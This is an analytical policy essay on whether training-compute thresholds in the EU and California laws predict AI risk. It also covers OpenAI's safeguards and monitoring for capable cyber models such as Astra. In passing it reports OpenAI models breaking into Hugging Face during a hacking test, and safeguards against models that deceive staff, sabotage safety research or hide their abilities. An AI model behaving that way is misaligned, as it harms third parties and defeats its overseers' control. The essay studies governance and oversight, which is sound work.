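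*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. Over the paper's sample period, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by as much as 8,000-fold.

The same study found that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. This is a problem for a fixed threshold even when it is new. At the extreme, one company could need 10^26 operations for a model that another could train with 1.6 × 10^24. California would cover only the first company, and the second would fall below even the EU's threshold.

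### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until late 2026, the claim that leading models could stay below 10^26 training operations rested on outside estimates. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below that level, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". A LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes him and adds that many of the models used considerably less.

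According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), McCandlish argued that outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

Anthropic had expected otherwise, telling a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note posted in March 2025 (Willison, 2025). The disclosure about models released in 2026 also casts doubt on Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, though it doesn't strictly cover Opus 4, which came out in 2025.

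Anthropic can release any Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without the transparency report and incident reporting that SB 53 requires for frontier models. The EU's upper tier would still cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

McCandlish did not give a total for any model or name the models on either side of the line. He said "most," so the strongest ones could be above it. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that if the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods have since cut the number needed to a third, matching it would still take about 10^26. On that guess, California's threshold would cover a new model of Fable's strength today but might not a year from now.

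The counting method is also unclear. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial run, such as reinforcement learning. But if several Claude releases share a base model, the figure matches SB 53's cumulative total only if McCandlish counted that base again for each release. The public account also leaves open whether the figure includes compute used to generate training data.

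Anthropic has mixed interests in the subject. IT之家 reports that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish accepts that this could affect Anthropic more than most others, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. Asking for stricter rules for itself gives Anthropic some credibility. But the efficiency claim is also good advertising to customers and investors, because it means Anthropic gets more from each chip than its rivals do. Outsiders cannot check that comparison without compute totals.

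It is reasonable to accept that a leading developer released frontier models below 10^26 in 2026, even if the exact number of such models is unknown. This central claim does not depend on the comparison. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing such figures hurts a company competitively, and a false statement would be risky for a company that must be able to show regulators whether its models are above a legal threshold.

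IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold for the Hugging Face intrusion falling outside regulation. This part of the argument is less convincing because the intrusion involved OpenAI's models, whose compute totals are not public, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed SB 53's harm requirements.

Data on the models' training show a similar pace. On the day of McCandlish's statement, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training run. OpenAI had released its own record the month before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs or better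 methods could produce such a drop, and a curve of loss over time doesn't show how much each contributed. McCandlish's statement suggests that better methods accounted for much of the improvement, at least at Anthropic.

### Whether the number should go up or down

The two ways a threshold goes out of date call for opposite fixes. If too many models are above the threshold, the obvious fix is to raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26. If dangerous models are below it, the fix is to lower it, and Anthropic proposes lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

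Part of the disagreement is over what "ordinary" means. Ho describes a measure called effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer uses by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date. If efficiency triples every year, 10^25 operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, the most capable model on the market in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 should therefore be considerably more capable than GPT-4, even though it is small compared with the largest training runs of that year.

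Legislators who worry about a particular ability, such as expert-level help with making a pathogen, should lower their threshold over time. The compute needed to reach that ability keeps falling, so they should regard a new model as more dangerous than a 2023 model trained with the same compute. The ability also does not become safer because other models have overtaken it. Legislators who worry about abilities that nobody has seen before will want to watch the most advanced models, so their threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Older abilities might also matter less if hospitals, software companies and others have had time to prepare for them.

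California's legislators seem to have wanted SB 53 to cover both models that could cause a given amount of harm and models at the frontier. The law defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, while its yearly review is meant to keep its definition of a frontier model up to date. A single compute threshold cannot track both, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time while the compute used to train frontier models rises.

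Lowering the threshold also works only for a while. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a stricter regime than any in force, in which governments prohibit training above a compute threshold. Barnett argues that officials would have to lower the threshold whenever developers learned to train dangerous models beneath it, and would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train one, controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

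One NVIDIA A100 running at full speed for a year carries out about 10^22 operations. If training efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would be within reach of that one chip in about eight years. If efficiency improves tenfold every year, it would take four. This rough estimate ignores the chip's limited memory and assumes that progress never slows, so the real date could be much later. Long before then, a threshold low enough to cover models with that ability would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

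### American limits on computer exports

The US government faced a similar problem with ordinary computers in the 1990s. It restricted computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules from January 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in countries such as China, India and Russia, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer there. In 1997, Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries.

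Chip makers soon reached that speed in products for offices and homes. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement showing tanks around its new Power Mac G4 desktop, because the computer was fast enough for the export limits to apply. The notification level had not changed for more than three years. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised it to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, 12,500 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 95 times the level before July 1999.

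Even at that pace, the threshold fell behind. The 1997 law delayed each increase by 180 days, a period Congress later cut to 60. The increase announced in July 1999 therefore took effect only in early 2000, around the time the White House announced the next one.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because a country could link many slower, unrestricted computers to get the performance of a restricted one. In August 2002 it criticised the justification for the latest increase, which focused on how widely available the new processors were and did not properly assess what foreign militaries could do with them.

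The export limits thus restricted desktop computers that anyone could buy in an American shop, without stopping a determined government from linking such machines into a supercomputer. Raising the limit lifted the restrictions on desktops but made it easier to assemble a supercomputer, because each linked machine could be faster. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only high-precision floating-point arithmetic and gives the processors in ordinary computers less weight than the vector processors that some supercomputers used.

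## How well training compute predicts risk

US limits on computer exports failed partly because a computer's speed was a poor guide to what a foreign military could do with it. A training-compute threshold similarly assumes that models above it are more dangerous than models below it. If compute is only loosely related to danger, raising or lowering the threshold helps little.

A compute threshold's predictive validity is how well training compute, measured beforehand, predicts the risk it is used to predict.

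### An invented example

Suppose a country has 200 AI models, of which 20 are hazardous. Its legal threshold catches 30 models, including 12 of the hazardous ones. These figures are invented.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The threshold catches 12 of the 20 hazardous models (60%) and misses eight (false negatives). It also catches 18 harmless models (false positives), so 40% of the 30 models it catches are hazardous. That is much better than chance, since 30 models picked at random would include about three hazardous ones.

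If the threshold is only a first filter, the 60% matters most, because the eight hazardous models below it get no further review. If it is the final test, both figures have to be high, because the developers of the 18 harmless models above it would carry the full duties for no benefit.

A lower threshold might cover 100 models, including 19 of the 20 hazardous ones. That is 95% of the hazardous models, but only 19% of the models covered would be hazardous. A regulator with enough staff could reasonably use this threshold as a first filter, but using it as the final test would mostly burden developers of harmless models.

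Filling in the table for real models would mean testing models below the threshold too, which none of the laws described so far requires. Researchers have instead studied parts of the claim that compute predicts risk. Heim and Koessler break it into three correlations, between compute and prediction loss, loss and capabilities, and capabilities and risk. They accept that all three are imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

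The chain reduces to two links, from compute to general capability and from general capability to harm. Even two fairly strong links can make a weak chain. If the relationships are linear, and compute affects harm only through capability, the correlations multiply:

correlation of compute with harm = correlation of compute with capability × correlation of capability with harm

With invented correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so compute would explain about 23% of the variation in harm.

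### From compute to general capability

The most detailed recent test of the first link is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer.

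Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Adding release period and developer raised this to about 53%. The rest came from differences between individual models, such as how their developers fine-tuned them. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute alone explained 45%.

According to the fitted equation, ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. For the larger half of the major developers' models, which are the ones closest to legal thresholds, the same increase would raise a 50% score to only about 61%.

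Models also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute, even when the same company released them in the same period. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, the researchers found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26. That difference in compute is larger than the tenfold difference between the EU and Californian thresholds.

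The paper's best-known finding is much more favourable to compute, attributing 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale. This figure comes from splitting the scores of the best model in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) into the parts that the equation assigns to compute, period, developer and the model itself. It therefore describes how much of a top model's score comes from scale. It does not show how well compute would separate leading models in the same year, which is what a threshold has to do.

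The frontier figure also depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, since OpenAI has not published it. The paper uses about 4 × 10^27 operations, nearly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. If GPT-4.5 took as much compute as Grok 3, compute would have grown about 580-fold between the two top models instead of 5,000-fold. By the paper's equation, a 580-fold increase would still account for almost 90% of the improvement. The researchers also repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute was estimated, and scale remained the main driver.

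*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives a simple formula linking training operations to benchmark scores and concludes that accuracy "scales predictably with training compute". Such a formula helps a developer plan its own runs, but a regulator has to compare models from many developers, and the results there are weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Owen that found benchmark performance moderately predictable from compute, and another by Ruan and colleagues that found a regular relationship within certain families of models.

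Some strong models have used little compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on two benchmarks rose with compute, but that recent models like DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 was below the EU's threshold for systemic risk unless turning V3 into R1 took twice as much compute as training V3.

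Denain also had to leave out many of the best models, including o1, for lack of compute estimates. This weakness is common in the research because the models that matter most to a regulator often come from the developers that disclose least. The correlations therefore come mainly from other models.

Differences in release date can also make compute look like a better predictor than it is. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. In a sample that spans several years, newer models have both more compute and better methods, so a simple correlation between compute and capability includes the effect of better methods. The study of 809 models avoids much of this problem by adjusting for the release period.

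### From general capability to harm

A model that does well on general tests is also likely to be good at particular skills, including dangerous ones. When Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks, the typical correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8, whether or not the two tested the same kind of skill. The median correlation between each benchmark and Epoch's index of general capability was 0.90, partly because each benchmark feeds into the index.

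The lowest of those correlations was 0.46, so the index explained only about a fifth of the variation on that benchmark. A threshold based on general capability would be much better at predicting a dangerous skill, such as finding security holes, if that skill follows the index as closely as the typical benchmark does than if it follows it as loosely as this one.

According to Heim and Koessler, the harm a dangerous skill causes also depends on whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, and how well institutions cope with attacks and accidents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, the outcome depended on both how well the models could hack and how well OpenAI had contained them.

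Greater capability can reduce some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and a more robust one is harder to trick. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and add that no data exist to show whether this benefit outweighs the added danger from misuse and wider use. Their argument requires the added danger to outweigh the benefit at the top of the range, which is plausible for help with weapons or cyberattacks but less obvious for biased or inaccurate answers.

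Researchers have argued about this second link far more than they have measured it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), co-written by Sara Hooker, examined research on two routes to biological harm: language models that help with information and planning, and specialised tools that help create new biological agents. It found the studies nascent, often speculative, or limited in their methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Models have improved a great deal since, so that conclusion is little evidence about today's models, but a threshold would need the kind of evidence whose methods the paper criticised.

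### Biological models

Biology is the hardest case for compute thresholds. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences.

Very few models crossed it while it was in force. Heim and Koessler reported that, as of July 2024, researchers had estimated one model to be above the line. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM clearly qualified, with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens:

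6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Evo 2, a model that learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers used about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. If the larger version trained on all of them, the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24, or 22 times the threshold.

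Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* described potential gaps in the order's coverage. It found that the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, is one such specialised model. A single threshold will therefore tend to catch the language models and miss the specialised ones, regardless of which are more useful to an attacker.

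Lowering the threshold far enough to include specialised tools creates another problem. Heim and Koessler say these tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a great many laboratories could train one. They were also unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology, because the evidence linking compute to ability was thin and data quality seemed to matter much more. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also describes how well compute predicts these tools' capability and risk as an open question. It was published by GovAI, an AI governance research centre where Heim and Koessler worked when they wrote their paper.

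RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have ranked biological tools by risk without using compute. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how they identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and the design of viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). They scored 57 of the most advanced on how much each tool's capabilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

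RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. Zakaria adds that more than 60% of the top-rated tools are open source and that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute. Anyone can copy an open-source tool, which raises its risk score without changing its training compute.

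Neither source compares the ratings with training compute. A researcher could do this simply by looking up the compute of the 57 tools and counting how many of the 13 red ones exceeded 10^23 operations. If two did, for example, the executive order's threshold would have covered only 15% of the highest-concern tools, even if it also covered few harmless ones. Some developers may not have published enough information to calculate their tools' compute, but Epoch has already collected compute figures for biological models.

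Even if training compute matched the ratings perfectly, that would not show how well it predicts harm, because the ratings assess what a tool could contribute to misuse. The 57 tools were also selected from advanced ones, so the share rated red can't be generalized to all biological tools.

Evo 2 gives more direct evidence that data can matter independently of compute. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, its developers deliberately left viruses that can infect human cells out of the training data, and the model performed worse on human viruses as a result. A second model trained with the same number of operations on data that included those viruses would probably be better at tasks involving them, and more hazardous, but a compute threshold would treat the two models alike. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies a shortage of functional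 data, meaning measurements of what a sequence does, as a current barrier to more capable models. If that is right, a laboratory with unusually good measurements could make a larger advance than one with ten times as many chips.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 253 of 1,196 biological models released after September 2024, about one in five, were fine-tuned versions of existing models. The most common starting point by far was ESM-2, a family of protein language models. A team that fine-tunes an existing model may use very little compute and still produce a very capable tool.

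*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats risk as depending on both the model and its circumstances. It assigns risk tiers by misuse-relevant capability, accessibility and the possible consequences of the biological function involved. It rates protein design as a moderate risk, but as a leading concern when the user can also have the designs made in a laboratory. A measurement of the model alone, such as training compute or a test score, could not capture that difference.

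### The 2024 debate over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in July 2024. It concluded that the compute thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler answered the same year that the essay pointed to real challenges but lacked nuance about what such thresholds are for. Both sides agreed that compute is a poor measure of risk but disagreed about whether it is good enough for initial screening.

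Hooker's first premise is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Comparing parameters exaggerates the gap in compute. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama therefore outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which supports the premise, but less dramatically than the parameter counts suggest.

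Heim and Koessler reply that, for a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed, but in their view these improvements arrive gradually enough for regulators to adjust. The study of 809 models has since strengthened Hooker's premise below the frontier, where efficiency varies enormously. It also supported Heim and Koessler at the frontier, where the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, at least until March 2025. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defended thresholds on the basis of the same observation.

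That observation is weaker now that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 have turned out to use fewer than 10^26 training operations. The best models may still be the largest, but a regulator can no longer assume that every model near the frontier exceeds a given compute threshold.

The two sides also disagreed about how much improvements made after the initial training run matter. Hooker argued that training compute misses techniques that can greatly change a model's abilities, such as extra computation when the model answers a question. Heim and Koessler acknowledged estimates that such improvements can be worth five to 20 times the original compute. They still advised regulators not to count fine-tuning, because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. They also thought later improvements were unlikely to move a model several generations ahead.

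This part of their defence has aged worst. Two months after Hooker's essay, OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, against six for models without this kind of reasoning. The figures do not separate the effect of extra compute from that of the method, but a count of pre-training compute alone would not have reflected the faster progress in either case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. The EU and California avoided part of the problem by also counting later training, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice.

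Training compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer its users, which can make up for some missing training. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation for answering, because gains level off unless researchers find ways to extend them. How far a small model can catch up with a larger one therefore depends on how good those methods are.

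Hooker also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a particular threshold. If officials set it too high, it becomes "decorative". Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty but argue that not knowing what a model of unprecedented size will be able to do is a reason to examine it first.

Later evidence has only partly undermined Hooker here. Researchers now predict average benchmark scores better, as the 2025 scaling formula shows. But an average score does not show when a model will first be able to help design a pathogen, and none of these studies ties 10^25 or 10^26 operations to a specific danger. Heim and Koessler's argument holds up best for a threshold that moves with the largest training runs, and gives little support to a fixed number that many ordinary models have already passed.

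Hooker also objected that the thresholds ignored existing models. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise rare pieces of training data, which can leak private information, but these problems appear far below 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should have nothing to do with compute. They would address biased hiring with rules on hiring systems, and privacy and copyright with rules for all general-purpose models. They reserve compute thresholds for rare, large-scale harms. This answers the objection as long as a country also has those other rules. The EU does, while the United States has no general federal AI law. Hooker's claim that almost no deployed model met the thresholds is out of date, since Epoch counted 33 models at or above the EU threshold by mid-2025.

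The last dispute is over how easily developers can evade compute thresholds. Hooker warned that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it, and that vague rules on counting operations would invite loopholes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since answered many of the questions about counting, which weakens the point about loopholes more in Europe than in California. Heim and Koessler consider compute harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer who cuts it also loses capability. Distillation is an exception. A model can also escape a threshold simply because it was trained efficiently, though Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress.

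The disagreement is about hazardous models that a threshold misses, like the eight in the invented example. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter, so such misses would undermine their case, and Hooker's examples of capable small models suggest that they may occur. Heim and Koessler answer that other regulations partly cover dangerous models trained with little compute. The Commission's power to designate smaller models also helps, but California has no equivalent, so the defence fits the European law much better than the Californian one.

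Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and basing it on an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares the harm caused by models above a legal threshold with the harm caused by models below it. That comparison would need each model's training compute, a record of serious incidents, and some measure of how many people used each model, since a widely used model has more chances to cause harm.

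Data on compute, usage and incidents are all hard to get. Developers often keep their compute and usage figures secret, and the laws themselves bias the incident record. Because California's reporting duty stops at its compute threshold, the state will receive fewer reports about smaller models even if they cause just as much harm. A researcher who relied on those reports would overestimate how well the threshold works.

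Serious incidents are also rare, which makes differences in risk hard to detect. Suppose 2% of models above a threshold and 1% of those below it cause a serious incident. A study would need roughly 2,300 models on each side to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Epoch's median forecast is that only 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. If the true rates were 20% and 5%, about 72 models on each side would be enough, but the public would notice incidents that common without a study.

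A more practical design would be to give the same tests for dangerous capabilities to a random sample of models from both sides of a threshold. Many developers publish their models' weights, so researchers could start with those without anyone's permission. The results would fill in all four cells of the table in the invented example, including the one for hazardous models below the threshold. They would not show how well the tests predict real harm.

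Without direct evidence, experts remain divided. In 2024, while legislators in several countries were adopting compute thresholds, Cohere said the scientific community was debating whether they were suitable. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI researchers have no established way to determine what they agree on about policy. Bommasani thinks the *International AI Safety Report* gathers evidence well but should not also try to form a consensus.

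Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on this task and learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel's authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement. Where they cannot agree, they describe the competing interpretations and state their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. Under that method, experts on compute thresholds would have to assign a likelihood to a claim such as "most models capable of expert-level help with a pathogen have taken more than 10^25 operations to train". Bommasani wrote the proposal before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI, and adds in a note that the panel's exact function was still unclear.

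## Thresholds based on what a model can do

If training compute predicts danger only loosely, legislators could instead test each model for dangerous abilities. The law would then cover a small model that can help a novice make a pathogen and exclude a huge model that cannot. Developers could not avoid the law by training more efficiently, so officials would not have to keep lowering the threshold.

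None of the laws compared so far bases its threshold on what a model can do. The EU Act and the revoked US executive order refer to capabilities but use a compute figure in practice. The EU can designate further models, but test scores are only one of the criteria.

### Five decisions behind a capability threshold

Legislators who want a capability threshold have to make five decisions. The table illustrates them with invented answers for a model's ability to hack.

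| Decision | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capability | What must the model be able to do? | Find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without human help |
| Choose a test | Which tasks stand in for that ability? | Writing working attacks on 20 recently discovered browser flaws |
| Set a passing score | How much success is enough? | At least 10 of the 20 |
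| Say who runs the test, and when | The company, an auditor or the state? Before release or earlier? | An outside laboratory, before the company uses the model internally |
| Attach a duty | What must the developer then do? | Keep the model off the internet until its safeguards pass an inspection |

A test score is also a proxy, though a closer one than compute, and a test distinguishes models less well as they improve. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, separated models well in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A law with a threshold of 85% would soon have covered nearly every leading model. A threshold of 95% would have covered none, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

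A passing score also has to allow for luck. Suppose a model would succeed on 45% of browser flaws in the long run, just under the 50% needed to pass. It would pass a test of 20 flaws about 41% of the time, but a test of 200 flaws only about 9% of the time. A longer test is more reliable, but experts have to build every task, and a task stops being useful once its answer appears in training data.

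Companies currently run most of these tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because this has gone badly in other industries. It describes four levels of assurance that an outside audit could provide. It recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible. It warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models.

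When a model is tested matters because it can do harm before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a test at launch would have come too late. Testing earlier is also risky, since that intrusion began during a hacking test.

### Company thresholds with legal force

California leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer chooses its own capability thresholds, tests its own models and decides what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It sets all this out in its safety framework, which it must then follow by law. New York and Illinois copied this approach.

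Letting developers write their own capability thresholds has advantages, because they know their models better than legislators do and can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute. But the state can enforce only what the company wrote, and a vague commitment gives the company more room to dispute a fine than a precise one does. Two companies with equally dangerous models can also have quite different duties.

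OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, almost two years before SB 53. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model rated High until it has safeguards in place, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards during development as well.

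### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. But in the system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, though it applied the High safeguards anyway.

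An outside test supports the cautious version. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of short tasks on network security and 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 53% on evading detection. It completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular found it much like GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

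The argument was about what a High rating required. The framework includes extra safeguards in case a model acts against its developer, for example by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

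The Midas Project read the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the intent in the system card, which describes the safeguards as necessary when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It saw no breach because it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

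OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of a long task has fewer opportunities to do damage by itself. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained the condition in the same document that announced the High rating. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release, and SB 53 would have allowed it to do so.

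Even on OpenAI's reading, the autonomy condition had no proper test. The company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also seems to have used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but as lacking long-range autonomy because proxy tests had not demonstrated any. If the company had been equally cautious about both, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards on either reading.

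The case could have become the first test of SB 53, and Nolan estimated that fines could reach millions of dollars. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public decision has settled which reading is right. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use.

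Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not break it. The dispute suggests that even these rules are hard to enforce when the company writes the threshold, interprets it and runs the tests.

### The pause on Astra

Six months later, the same framework did affect OpenAI's actions. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if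 it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

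The threshold does not explain everything that OpenAI stopped that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had halted some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. It separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the general slowdown to both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it would have happened without the threshold. The rating's clearest effect is on monitoring. OpenAI already required monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training runs or tests. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose.

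OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts tested it on a well-protected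 browser and operating system, it broke through the defences of both.

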